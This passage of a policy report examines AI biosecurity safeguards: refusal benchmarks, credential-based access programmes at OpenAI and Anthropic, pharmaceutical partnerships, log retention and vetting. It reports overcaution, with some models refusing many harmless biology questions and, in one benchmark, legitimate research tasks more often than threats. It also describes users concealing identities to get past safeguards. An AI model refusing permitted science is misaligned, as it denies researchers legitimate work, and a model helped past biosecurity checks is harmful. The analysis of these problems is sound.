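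Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their mistakes were mostly on harmless questions about risky subjects, rather than ordinary biology. Unlike other developers' models, Anthropic's refused more conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The companies that block the most dangerous material thus tend to block more legitimate science too, although a company can increase the first without much change in the second. Between May and July, the share of restricted prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless prompts hardly changed.

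The Gemini result also shows that a model's safeguards can change quickly while its name stays the same. Over the same weeks, refusal rates fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Of the four models the researchers retested, only Claude Opus 4.8 had a steady refusal rate, at about 95%. A customer or regulator who relies on a test from the spring may therefore overestimate a model's current safeguards.

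At launch, Fable 5 passed its blocked biology questions to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the two restricted sets combined, so it refused at least 86% of the dual-use research prompts, even if every prompt it answered came from that set. The fallback therefore probably led to a refusal rather than a weaker answer for many of the questions a virologist would ask at work. Anthropic has since made Opus 5 the fallback for biology, and Opus 5 may behave differently.

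The four most cautious models shared a weakness with nearly all the others. One topic, which the researchers kept secret for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the restricted prompts that these four models should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. A developer that looked only at an overall score could easily miss a gap like this.

BioTIER has limits as a measure of safety. Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone. They asked single questions and did not test longer conversations, other languages or deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. Several AI firms helped pay for the test's development, though the researchers say funders had no part in designing it or writing the paper. The published results include no score for Fable, so they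 cannot fill in the figure missing from Anthropic's August update.

Open-weight models limit how much protection any one company's classifier can provide. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It estimates that closed models are about four months ahead. That lead may still matter a good deal if only the newest models can help with the hardest steps.

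### Why the content of a request is not enough

BioTIER's experts agreed on which questions belong in the dual-use set, but they did not recommend answering those questions the same way for everyone. Wybitul's argument explains why: if a vaccine researcher and a would-be weapon maker type the same sentence, a classifier that reads only that sentence has to treat them alike, and more training cannot change that.

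Wybitul concludes that the system needs information from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, such as an identity check, a university affiliation or an official certificate. The conversation alone is not enough, because users can invent a laboratory or a good cause. Blocking only the obviously harmful questions is not enough either, because a harmful project may involve many questions that look ordinary on their own.

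The proposed design combines that information with the classifier. A developer and its scientific advisers sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each one requires. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to produce restricted material, the system checks whether the user has the required credential. The vaccine researcher with a certificate gets the answer, while anyone else gets a message naming the missing credential. If the classifier is unsure, the system might answer but keep a fuller record for review.

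Dividing knowledge this finely has some precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the ingredients of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless research also needs, in which case finer categories would not help much. Wybitul proposed the design but did not test it on users. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built something similar with broader categories, and they lift the blocks for users whose applications they approve.

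Where a company already refuses a question, offering verification leaves legitimate users no worse off, because they can ignore the offer. Wybitul's case is weaker for questions that anyone can currently ask, because harmless users would have to prove who they are to keep the access they had. Wybitul argues that this would be tolerable for pathogens, since even a crude system that required verification for every such question would affect only 0.85% of requests. But that estimate comes from keyword matches on the topics of consumer conversations. The share would be far higher at a vaccine company, whose users lose most from a wrong block.

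## Who can get fuller access, and on what conditions?

A vaccine company whose requests keep triggering the classifier can apply for fuller access. OpenAI runs four programmes that might admit it, and Anthropic runs one. Asterisks in the table mark terms reported when Anthropic's programme opened on 17 September 2026. Those terms may have changed, because Anthropic said in November that it had recently expanded the programme.

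| | OpenAI: special access | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Select institutions that already have a service agreement | Organisations, including new customers | Eligible organisations worldwide | Qualified teams worldwide that build biological defences | Organisations; not individual plans or third-party platforms* |
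| What the company checks | Biosafety, security, intended use | Identity, authority to apply, research purpose, internal controls | Public benefit, governance, security | Qualifications, public benefit, defensive purpose | A whole team, or one project if the work is high-risk* |
| Models | General models | General ("mainline") models | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-Rosalind | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| What opens up | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | The biology work described in the application | A model built for life sciences | The same model, plus help with launching a tool | Looser life-science safeguards |
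| What stays closed | Weaponisation and other acute risks | Uses outside the approved application | The Research tier, without separate approval; products for outside customers | No separate list | Other safeguards, such as those on cybersecurity; some high-risk use of Mythos* |
| Duration | Not stated | No fixed term | Not stated | Not stated | One year, or six months for high-risk work; renewable* |
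| Price | Not stated | Not stated | Price list since 5 October 2026 | OpenAI sponsors access | Mythos 5.2: $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written |
| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None reported |

### OpenAI's general models

The special access programme is the hardest of the five for outsiders to apply to. An institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI and ask its account representative for an application. A laboratory whose university has no such agreement cannot apply, however good its biosafety record is. After admission, OpenAI's usual policies still apply, and the company continues to monitor for abuse.

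Applicants to Trusted Access for Biology Research can use an online form, which is also open to new customers. OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, proof that the person may apply on the organisation's behalf, and a biology purpose that fits the organisation's mission. A diagnostics company with questions about viral genomes clearly meets the last requirement, while an advertising agency with the same questions clearly does not. A software company that wants to move into drug discovery is a harder case, because its stated mission is still to sell software.

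OpenAI may approve a broad range of uses, including vaccine development, public-health work, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would cover an investor's checks on a biotechnology company. But each customer may do only what its own approved application describes. If a laboratory gained access for diagnostics and then turned to vaccines, it would have to tell OpenAI in writing. OpenAI treats false or outdated information as a breach of both the biology terms and the customer's main contract, so a careless application could put the company's access to other OpenAI services at risk.

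OpenAI vets the organisation, and the organisation then has to supervise its own staff. The form asks applicants to vouch for several internal controls:

- channels for reporting misconduct, such as an anonymous hotline
- regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- separation of duties, so that no single person holds all the sensitive powers
- a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the programme

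An insider threat is misuse by someone with legitimate access. The customer must report any suspected misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms within 24 hours. A large drug company probably has most of these controls already. A start-up with five employees could name one of them as the insider-threat lead but would struggle to separate duties among so few people.

If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must also cover the damages and legal costs, even if its main contract says otherwise. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this are exempt.

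OpenAI commits to much less. It can end access without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme.

Some of this power is necessary for safety, since a company that suspects a weapon maker has gained access cannot wait out a notice period. But the clause is broader than that, letting OpenAI act to preserve the "safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business". A customer that lost access for a commercial reason would have trouble proving that OpenAI had exceeded its rights under the contract, and the terms offer no appeal.

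### GPT-Rosalind and the biodefence programme

OpenAI requires applicants for GPT-Rosalind to do legitimate research "with clear public benefit", have controls that prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI can check the controls and restrictions against documents, but whether the research qualifies is more a matter of opinion. A company developing the fifth drug of its type might argue that patients benefit from lower prices, and a reviewer might disagree. OpenAI's announcement gives no rule for such cases.

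Applicants no longer need to be American, so a small antibody company in Copenhagen or a university in Nairobi can apply if OpenAI considers it eligible.

When OpenAI opened the model to the rest of the world on 11 September, it promised that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. The Research tier now requires separate approval, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Unless "eligible" means approved separately for each tier, some customers admitted in September have received less than OpenAI told them to expect.

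Organisations without approval can still use OpenAI's free life sciences plugin, which connects the general models to more than 50 databases and biology tools for tasks such as looking up a protein's structure. The plugin makes these models more useful for research, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it loosens their safeguards.

Rosalind Biodefense is for teams that build early outbreak-detection systems and other defences against biological threats. OpenAI sponsors their access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch what they build. It invites academics, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and "mission-driven companies" to apply. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, develops software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can stop dangerous ones.

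The programme is in tension with OpenAI's rule that approved organisations may not build GPT-Rosalind into products for outside customers. OpenAI says it wants the programme to help create "products and interventions", and screening software is useful mainly if other companies adopt it. A developer could serve that aim and follow the rule by using the model to design a product that does not contain it. If OpenAI instead makes exceptions for biodefence, then it already has a way to supervise outside products, and makers of ordinary research software could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

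OpenAI has a separate route for public bodies, offering GPT-Rosalind to select US government and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions. It is also extending access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccines against epidemic threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to build the model into a system for screening mutant enzymes.

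### Anthropic's two levels

In June, Anthropic planned a smaller, more permissive program that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a few researchers. By September, the system card for Mythos 5.1 said only that vetted users would get relaxed safeguards. Anthropic also lists control over who gets these exemptions among its protections against known biological and chemical weapons, so vetting is part of its argument that its models are safe to sell, as well as a service to scientists.

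Under the reported terms, an organisation applies for either Standard Use, which covers a whole team and must be renewed every year, or High-risk Use, which covers a single project and must be renewed every six months. Anthropic was limiting Mythos at the high-risk level until the US government completed a review. Scientists with the most sensitive projects therefore had the least certain access to the strongest model, although they might still get Opus or Sonnet with looser safeguards.

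The two levels put very different burdens on a customer. A company with twenty high-risk projects would need twenty approvals, and a three-year project would need five renewals after its first approval. Frequent renewal lets Anthropic notice when a project no longer matches its stated purpose. It also makes planning harder in drug development, where OpenAI estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval. OpenAI's biology terms set no renewal date, but they don't guarantee access for any period either.

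The system card refers to vetted "individuals and organizations", but the reported terms exclude individual plans. A scientist would therefore need an employer or institution willing to apply. The terms also exclude third-party platforms, so a laboratory that buys Claude through a cloud provider would have to deal with Anthropic directly.

At Anthropic's current prices for Mythos 5.2, a vetted customer would pay $80 for the model to read five million tokens (words or parts of words) of papers and data and write one million. In June, the same work would have cost $100 with Mythos 5, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the price has fallen by a fifth.

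Anthropic runs a separate check for its discounted subscriptions. To qualify, the head of a laboratory has to verify that they hold a position at an academic or non-profit research institution, and can then add the rest of the group. When Anthropic announced the offer in August, a virologist who had passed this check could still have questions about viruses blocked.

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is further along than its life sciences programme. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access and invites security teams to apply for the one that suits their work. Defenders of critical software began using a Mythos model in April under an earlier programme, Project Glasswing, which Anthropic then expanded by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. The first life scientists joined a Mythos programme only in August.

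### The directive of June 2026

The US government can override all these arrangements. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a government directive, soon after launching them. Ordinary subscribers lost access to Fable, including those who had never asked it about biology. Anthropic apologised for the disruption in a short notice that did not give a reason.

A later notice identified the measures as export controls, legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or people. Access returned in stages. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" with government approval, and the government lifted the controls. By mid-July at the latest, digit.fyi had reported Fable 5's return after an "export control reversal".

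Anthropic did not connect the directive with biology in its notices, and the customers using Mythos at the time were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The suspension may still have delayed access for biologists. On 9 June Anthropic had said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks", but it did not announce the first participants until 27 August. That announcement does not mention the suspension, so the delay may have had other causes.

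### Who decides

The companies normally decide whom to admit and on what terms. OpenAI calls its procedure for GPT-Rosalind "our qualification and safety review process" and does not describe any government role in approving a drug company. Some public bodies use OpenAI's models, and others, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, work with the company on biosecurity.

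The government's power over access was clearest in June, when a directive stopped Anthropic from supplying customers it had already accepted. For a time, organisations needed approval from both Anthropic and the government to use Mythos 5. The two also share control, though more narrowly, under the reported review of Mythos for high-risk biology, in which Anthropic can approve a project but the government has some say in how much of the strongest model Anthropic provides.

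The division of responsibility between Anthropic and the US government is less clear in the day-to-day running of the company's biology programme. In June Anthropic planned to expand access to Mythos "in consultation with" the government, and in August it was setting up the life-sciences programme "in partnership with" the government. The August announcement does not say whether officials help to write the criteria, see the names of applicants or can veto one. A rejected company might therefore not know whether to complain to Anthropic or to the government.

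Foreign applicants are in an even weaker position. US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 and the first to receive GPT-Rosalind. A French vaccine laboratory may now qualify for GPT-Rosalind, but its access to either company's models also depends on the export policy of the US government, which is not accountable to French voters and which the laboratory may have little chance to lobby.

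## How do pharmaceutical partnerships fit into the tiers?

AI developers and drug companies call almost any deal between them a "partnership", from a bulk subscription to months of joint laboratory work. These deals fall into at least four types, which differ greatly in the access they give to restricted biology capabilities.

| Relation | Named cases | Access to restricted biology |
|---|---|---|
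| Paying customer | Sanofi, AbbVie, AstraZeneca and Novo Nordisk, at Anthropic | None automatically; the customer still has to pass vetting |
| Launch customer | Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Early use of a restricted model |
| Joint research partner | Bristol Myers Squibb, Generate Biomedicines, Enveda, BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs and The Column Group, at Anthropic | Depends on the project; the partner also works with the developer's own scientists |
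| The developer's own drug programme | Anthropic's muscular dystrophy programmes; Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind | The developer decides for itself |

A company can have several of these relationships at once. Bristol Myers Squibb became a large customer in May 2026, when, according to Quartz (2026), it agreed to give its workforce of more than 30,000 access to Claude. By October it was also a research partner.

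### Customers and early customers

Most of what drug companies buy from AI developers has little to do with dangerous biology. In Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, Sanofi's chief digital officer says that about 60,000 Sanofi employees use its Claude-based assistant every day, in departments from research to human resources.

The news article *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, that nine of the world's ten largest drug companies were Anthropic customers on 30 September and that each had paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. That is a small sum for a company of that size, and any of the nine could have spent it on programming and paperwork. We can therefore infer that the industry uses Claude widely, but not how many of these companies have Mythos with looser biology safeguards.

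A partnership announcement may reveal little about which access tier a pharmaceutical company has. Novo Nordisk announced a "collaboration" with Anthropic on 16 September. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the first project will test Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, on selected R&D tasks. Novo also expects to use Anthropic's models to write software, and it disclosed no financial terms. It was already using Claude for clinical documents, and Claude Science is in public beta, so nothing in the announced plan requires a restricted tier. Anthropic did not list Novo among its six research partners in October. For now, Novo looks like a large customer with a joint trial project, although the two companies say they will work together to find and solve problems in drug development.

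The launch customers for GPT-Rosalind did get early access that others lacked, and using the model during the preview did not consume their existing credits. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* names four of them, of which only Amgen and Moderna are drug companies. Thermo Fisher supplies laboratories, and the Allen Institute is a non-profit research organisation. If the preview lasted until OpenAI's price list took effect on 5 October, the first customers had more than five months to learn the tool at little cost.

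Organisations outside the United States could not apply until 11 September, so Amgen had a head start of almost five months over European competitors. American competitors could apply from the beginning, so Amgen's lead over them lasted only until OpenAI approved them.

### What Anthropic's research partners did

According to Anthropic's October post on drug development, its scientists had worked closely with the six partners over several months. The journalist 龙 describes each partner's results in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Three of the six projects involved designing molecules, and Fable still routes requests on that subject to a weaker model.

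CAR-T therapy reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Generate Biomedicines wants to extend it from blood cancers to solid tumours. Six of the company's scientists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to redesign a stretch of the therapy's genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version. In laboratory tests, immune cells carrying it made about ten times as many tumour-recognising receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer.

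Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergy with a drug that pulls IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, off immune cells instead of only neutralising IgE in the blood. Claude turned this goal into a detailed plan and then, almost on its own, produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. Early screening found three that bind IgE and 20 that detach it from cells, including three that detach it better than the current standard drug.

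BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its candidate molecules in ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reanalysed the raw data and changed the measurements and the experimental plan. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before. One cancer-targeting candidate became stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and another clumped more than 100 times more slowly.

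These are good laboratory results, but it is hard to say how much Claude contributed to them. BigHat's business is combining AI with an automated laboratory, so it would have improved its molecules anyway, and none of the three projects had a parallel team working without the model. As 刘 points out, a molecule that binds more tightly is also still far from a medicine that helps patients.

The evidence from Enveda is easier to interpret, because people and the model read the same documents. Enveda's manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on paperwork. In 1,061 pages of manufacturing records, Claude found all eleven problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. People spent less than three hours on the review, down from more than 25. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, compared with about three months for a human draft. That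 comparison is fair only if the three months were mostly writing and did not include weeks of waiting for colleagues' comments.

Bristol Myers Squibb, the last of the six to join, uses Claude to analyse plans for early clinical trials and estimate their chances of success. The two companies intend to expand this work in 2027. The Column Group is setting up a drug company called Pleiades, meant to run many ambitious projects with a small staff. Its first tool, built on Claude, evaluates whether biological targets are worth pursuing and has assessed 45 target-disease pairs.

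Reviewing manufacturing records and planning trials rarely require answers that could help someone make a weapon. A small company outside the trusted-access programme could probably use the public version of Claude to do much of what Enveda and Bristol Myers Squibb did. It would have more trouble reproducing the work of Generate, Divergence or BigHat, because the safeguards restrict molecular design.

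### Anthropic becomes a drug developer

Anthropic's own move into biology began with tools. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old start-up. Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* that the staff would join the group that makes Anthropic's products for the biotechnology industry. Anthropic has confirmed the purchase but not the price. A month later, SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) described laboratories that Anthropic had opened for basic research.

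At the launch of Claude Science in June, Anthropic also announced drug programmes of its own. They would cover the preclinical stage, before any tests on people, and focus on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said it was doing this because the work suited its mission and because first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools for the rest of the industry.

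In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. It did not announce the purchase until 27 October, and the price remains undisclosed. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) notes that Mithril also had money from the investment firm Atlas Venture, part-time scientific advisers and eleven outside laboratories to do the experiments. Tranbarger used Claude to manage the contracts, schedules and data. Mithril's two projects are now among Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes.

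Both projects concern rare inherited diseases in which muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them. Mithril's treatment is a bispecific antibody, a molecule that binds to the muscle cell at one site and to the surrounding tissue at another. For one of the diseases, LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, Mithril went from the idea to tests in mice in under 18 months. Mice given the highest dose scored about twice as high as untreated mice on grip strength and some other measures of muscle strength.

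Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group. If that group also had eight mice, a gap at least this large would occur about 28% of the time even if the drug had no effect. The strength measurements are therefore more encouraging than the survival figures. Anthropic expects to be ready for a human trial no earlier than the end of 2028.

Anthropic spoke to Reuters about its laboratory in mid-September, between the purchase in July and the announcement in October. In the interview, which appears in Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026), Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the head of life sciences, compared Anthropic's mix of in-house and outside laboratory work with that of most biotech companies. Anthropic said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology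 research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also told Reuters it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies".

By September, Anthropic had owned two drug programmes for about two months, and a biotech company deciding how much to show Anthropic would have wanted to know that. The remark about the laboratory may still be accurate, since outside contractors had done Mithril's experiments. Anthropic also did not say in September that it would stay out of drug discovery, and it could hardly have done so after its June announcement.

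Whether Anthropic competes with its customers depends on the customer. Deutscher suggests that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. A firm the size of Sanofi could then buy Anthropic's drug candidates. But many small biotech companies also make money by discovering candidates and licensing them to larger firms, and Anthropic's candidates would compete with theirs if it moves beyond neglected diseases.

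Anthropic's scientists also had access to a strong model before most outside biologists did. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company used Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. The models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and 22–35% of the individual designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical of such projects. Nine days after publishing these results, Anthropic announced the first participants in its life-sciences access programme.

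Some of this advantage is unavoidable, because a developer has to test a model's biology capabilities before deciding who may use them. The developer's own drug designers can also learn from those tests how to use the model most effectively.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has so far stayed closer to selling tools. On 20 October it announced its purchase of Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents help to run complicated drug projects, for example by working out how a manufacturing delay would affect a clinical trial. OpenAI is combining this technology with GPT-Rosalind. 刘 describes OpenAI as mainly a supplier of general models and research tools. OpenAI also does joint research, including work with Los Alamos National Laboratory on designing proteins and catalysts. A company that manages its drug projects through OpenAI's software would still show OpenAI a great deal about its plans, even if OpenAI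 never develops a drug.

Google entered drug development earlier than Anthropic and by a different route, through its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic designs drugs on a specialised platform, using technology related to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It works with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, and it resembles a biotech company more than a software supplier. Any worry about a developer that both sells a general model and designs drugs therefore applies to Google too.

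Isomorphic is a separate company with its own platform, while Anthropic runs its drug programmes inside the life sciences team that also works with outside partners. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has reportedly spun off its drug business as Anew Labs, which is said to have raised about $290 million from investors. Separate companies can still share information, but separation makes it easier to set rules about what they may share and to notice when someone breaks them.

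### Money, equity and exclusivity

The list prices of some models are public, but very little is known about individual deals. The published accounts of Anthropic's six research partnerships describe experiments and plans, but not who pays for the work, who owns the resulting molecules, or whether Anthropic receives royalties, shares or success-based payments. The same details are missing for Pleiades, including whether Anthropic has a stake in the new company.

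These terms affect the developer's incentives. If Anthropic charges only by the token, it earns the same whether a partner's drug succeeds or fails. With a royalty, it would earn more when its partner's drug outsold a competitor's, and that competitor might also be a customer. Anthropic would then have a reason to care which company got the better model. Royalties may exist even though none are mentioned, because companies often keep the terms of research deals confidential.

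There is better evidence that these partnerships are not exclusive, at least in the broadest sense. The Allen Institute was a launch customer for GPT-Rosalind, but Fortune (2026) had reported in February that it was also starting a partnership with Anthropic, alongside the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Anthropic works with many competing drug companies. Novartis works with Isomorphic, and its chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, sits on Anthropic's board.

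Narrower promises are still possible. For instance, Anthropic could agree not to help anyone else with a particular disease target for two years. Such a clause would be compatible with dozens of other partnerships, and outsiders could not detect it.

Narasimhan's seat on Anthropic's board is a fifth kind of tie, and it does not fit in the table. Directors are supposed to act in the company's interests, and experience running a large drug company is an obvious qualification for overseeing Anthropic's work in medicine. Other drug companies may still want to know whether the board sees anything about their projects, and whether Narasimhan leaves the room when it does.

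### What the developer can see

A drug company reveals a lot about its research when it uses a restricted model. A scientist who asks for help with an antibody might upload its unpublished sequence, the target it binds and the results of three failed experiments. If the company has not yet applied for a patent, these may be its most valuable secrets.

Although a classifier can check a request without storing it, Anthropic retains the traffic of Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. The rule is a compromise between safety and confidentiality, since an attacker could still spread requests over a longer period.

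Storing records for 30 days is long enough to matter to customers. If a company ran a ten-week project like BigHat's on a Mythos-class model, Anthropic would at times hold more than four weeks of the project's records, including the failures, from which a competitor could learn what not to try. Whether Anthropic's drug designers can read these records depends on which employees have access, for what purposes, and whether anyone checks.

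Anthropic advertises "custom data retention controls" for its largest business customers. Customers can reasonably decide how long to keep conversations about ordinary office work. But a malicious employee at a drug company would benefit from a short retention period, so a safety rule cannot leave the choice entirely to the customer.

Under another arrangement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data stay in the customer's own cloud. The customer keeps control of its secrets, and a break-in at the developer would expose fewer of them. Somebody still has to look for misuse, so the protection of those secrets depends on what leaves that cloud and when. An alert that a classifier has flagged a conversation reveals almost nothing about a drug. But an investigator may need to read the conversation to tell whether it concerns a vaccine or a weapon, and that could reveal the whole project.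 The arrangement also creates a safety risk, because an insider at the customer might be able to delete or alter the stored records.

Keeping the logs in the customer's cloud does little to protect a research partner, which deliberately shares its problems with Anthropic's scientists. 刘 quotes an employee of the AI drug company XtalPi, who says the big AI companies lack high-quality experimental data and cannot easily get it from public sources. Partners have such data. Even if Anthropic never looked at a safety log, its life sciences team would work with six drug developers and learn which experiments fail and where Claude gives bad advice. It could use some of that experience in its own programmes without copying any partner's molecule, and a confidentiality agreement could not easily prevent this.

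## Does vetting users reduce the risk of misuse?

Vetting users reduces risk compared with selling dual-use biology capabilities to anyone who pays, but it cannot make a model safer than blocking those capabilities for everyone would, because it lets some users past the block. Vetting also makes it easier for a developer to keep a strict block on everyone else, since it can make exceptions for users such as a vaccine laboratory. How much protection this gives depends largely on who is trying to misuse the model.

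### Novices

Novices usually have no organisation to apply through, so they stay on the public tier, where the classifier and the model's refusals limit the help they can get. Chan and colleagues write that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, and still lack expertise and practical skill. The results of the trial with 153 novices are consistent with this.

Tiered access therefore excludes almost all novices, but this may not prevent much harm. Better models or laboratory robots could change that. There are also far more novices than virologists, so even a small increase in each one's chance of success would matter.

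### Trained people without an accepted institution

A former biologist can still ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that even basic university training may let people benefit more from AI than novices do. Experts may gain even more. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that they can use AI agents to test and refine far more designs than before.

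An attacker without an institution asks questions that look like a working scientist's, so a classifier has little chance of telling the two apart. Requiring users to apply through an institution does separate them, and probably makes more difference here than for any other kind of attacker. However, someone with no institution may also have no laboratory in which to carry out a plan.

Some trained people belong to institutions that the developer would not accept. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists concealed their identities and used Claude for biological research from places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

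| Subject of the research | Effect of the safeguards | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, including how it spreads and evades immunity | Blocked the grant application that brought the case to light | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical, in Anthropic's estimate |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | None | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour |
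| Venom molecules, with painkillers as one aim | Very little | A catalogue of molecules and software to optimise them |
| Redesign of toxins under a national research programme | Very little | Design work and progress reports |

The classifier worked fairly well on the first two subjects, which its rules covered. It allowed the other work because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules or on weakening a virus. The bans were less effective. Anthropic closed the accounts in the chikungunya case in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

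Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biology is through programmes for trusted users. The cases partly support this, since the content of the requests did not establish what the research was for. In the chikungunya case, part of Anthropic's concern was about the institution rather than the science, because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

But nobody has shown that any of the five was a weapons project. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that excludes people by country therefore mostly excludes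 harmless work, while a scientist redesigning the same toxins at an American university might well pass vetting.

### Should institutions vouch for scientists?

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that developers of biological AI should spend less effort on judging outputs and more on judging users, because screening content works badly in biology. Software can compare a new genetic sequence with those of known pathogens, but it will miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them. Current methods cannot predict from a sequence alone whether it would be toxic or cause disease.

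Their model is banking. A bank cannot tell from a single transfer whether the money will pay for a crime, so it checks who its customers are and watches for unusual patterns. Feldman and colleagues propose three layers for biology:

- A research institution confirms a scientist's identity and purpose, and vouches for them to the developer.
- The developer screens outputs for similarity to known hazards, and a person reviews anything that does not fit the scientist's stated work.
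- The developer also looks for suspicious patterns over months, with human review before it suspends anyone.

In their example, a researcher developing influenza vaccines produces sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, a reviewer sees that they match the declared purpose, and the work continues. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, generated the same sequences, the reviewer would investigate further.

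The United States already controls dangerous pathogens in a similar way, through the Federal Select Agent Program. Federal law determines which pathogens and toxins the program covers and who may never handle them. The Justice Department assesses individuals for security risks, and the laboratory then decides which of its own staff get access.

Some evidence from general models suggests that content screening performs poorly. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine research tasks and 46 constructed threats, written by 14 experts. When LatchBio asked models to carry out both, the models refused the legitimate research more often than the threats. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threats, depending on the model.

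Marshall and colleagues got a better result with single questions. Most of their models answered nearly all the harmless ones, and several refused most of the dangerous ones. Perhaps long tasks are harder for models to judge than single questions. *Know Your Scientist* is also mainly about specialised design tools, which produce sequences that nobody can evaluate by reading, whereas an expert can often tell what a paragraph of laboratory advice could be used for. Content screening therefore seems weakest on new designs and dual-use work, and more useful against plain requests for known weapons.

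The obvious objection to vouching is that a university can know its virologist's standing, such as a doctorate and a clean safety record, without knowing the virologist's intent. According to Anthropic, the bird flu researcher was also affiliated with a credible institution.

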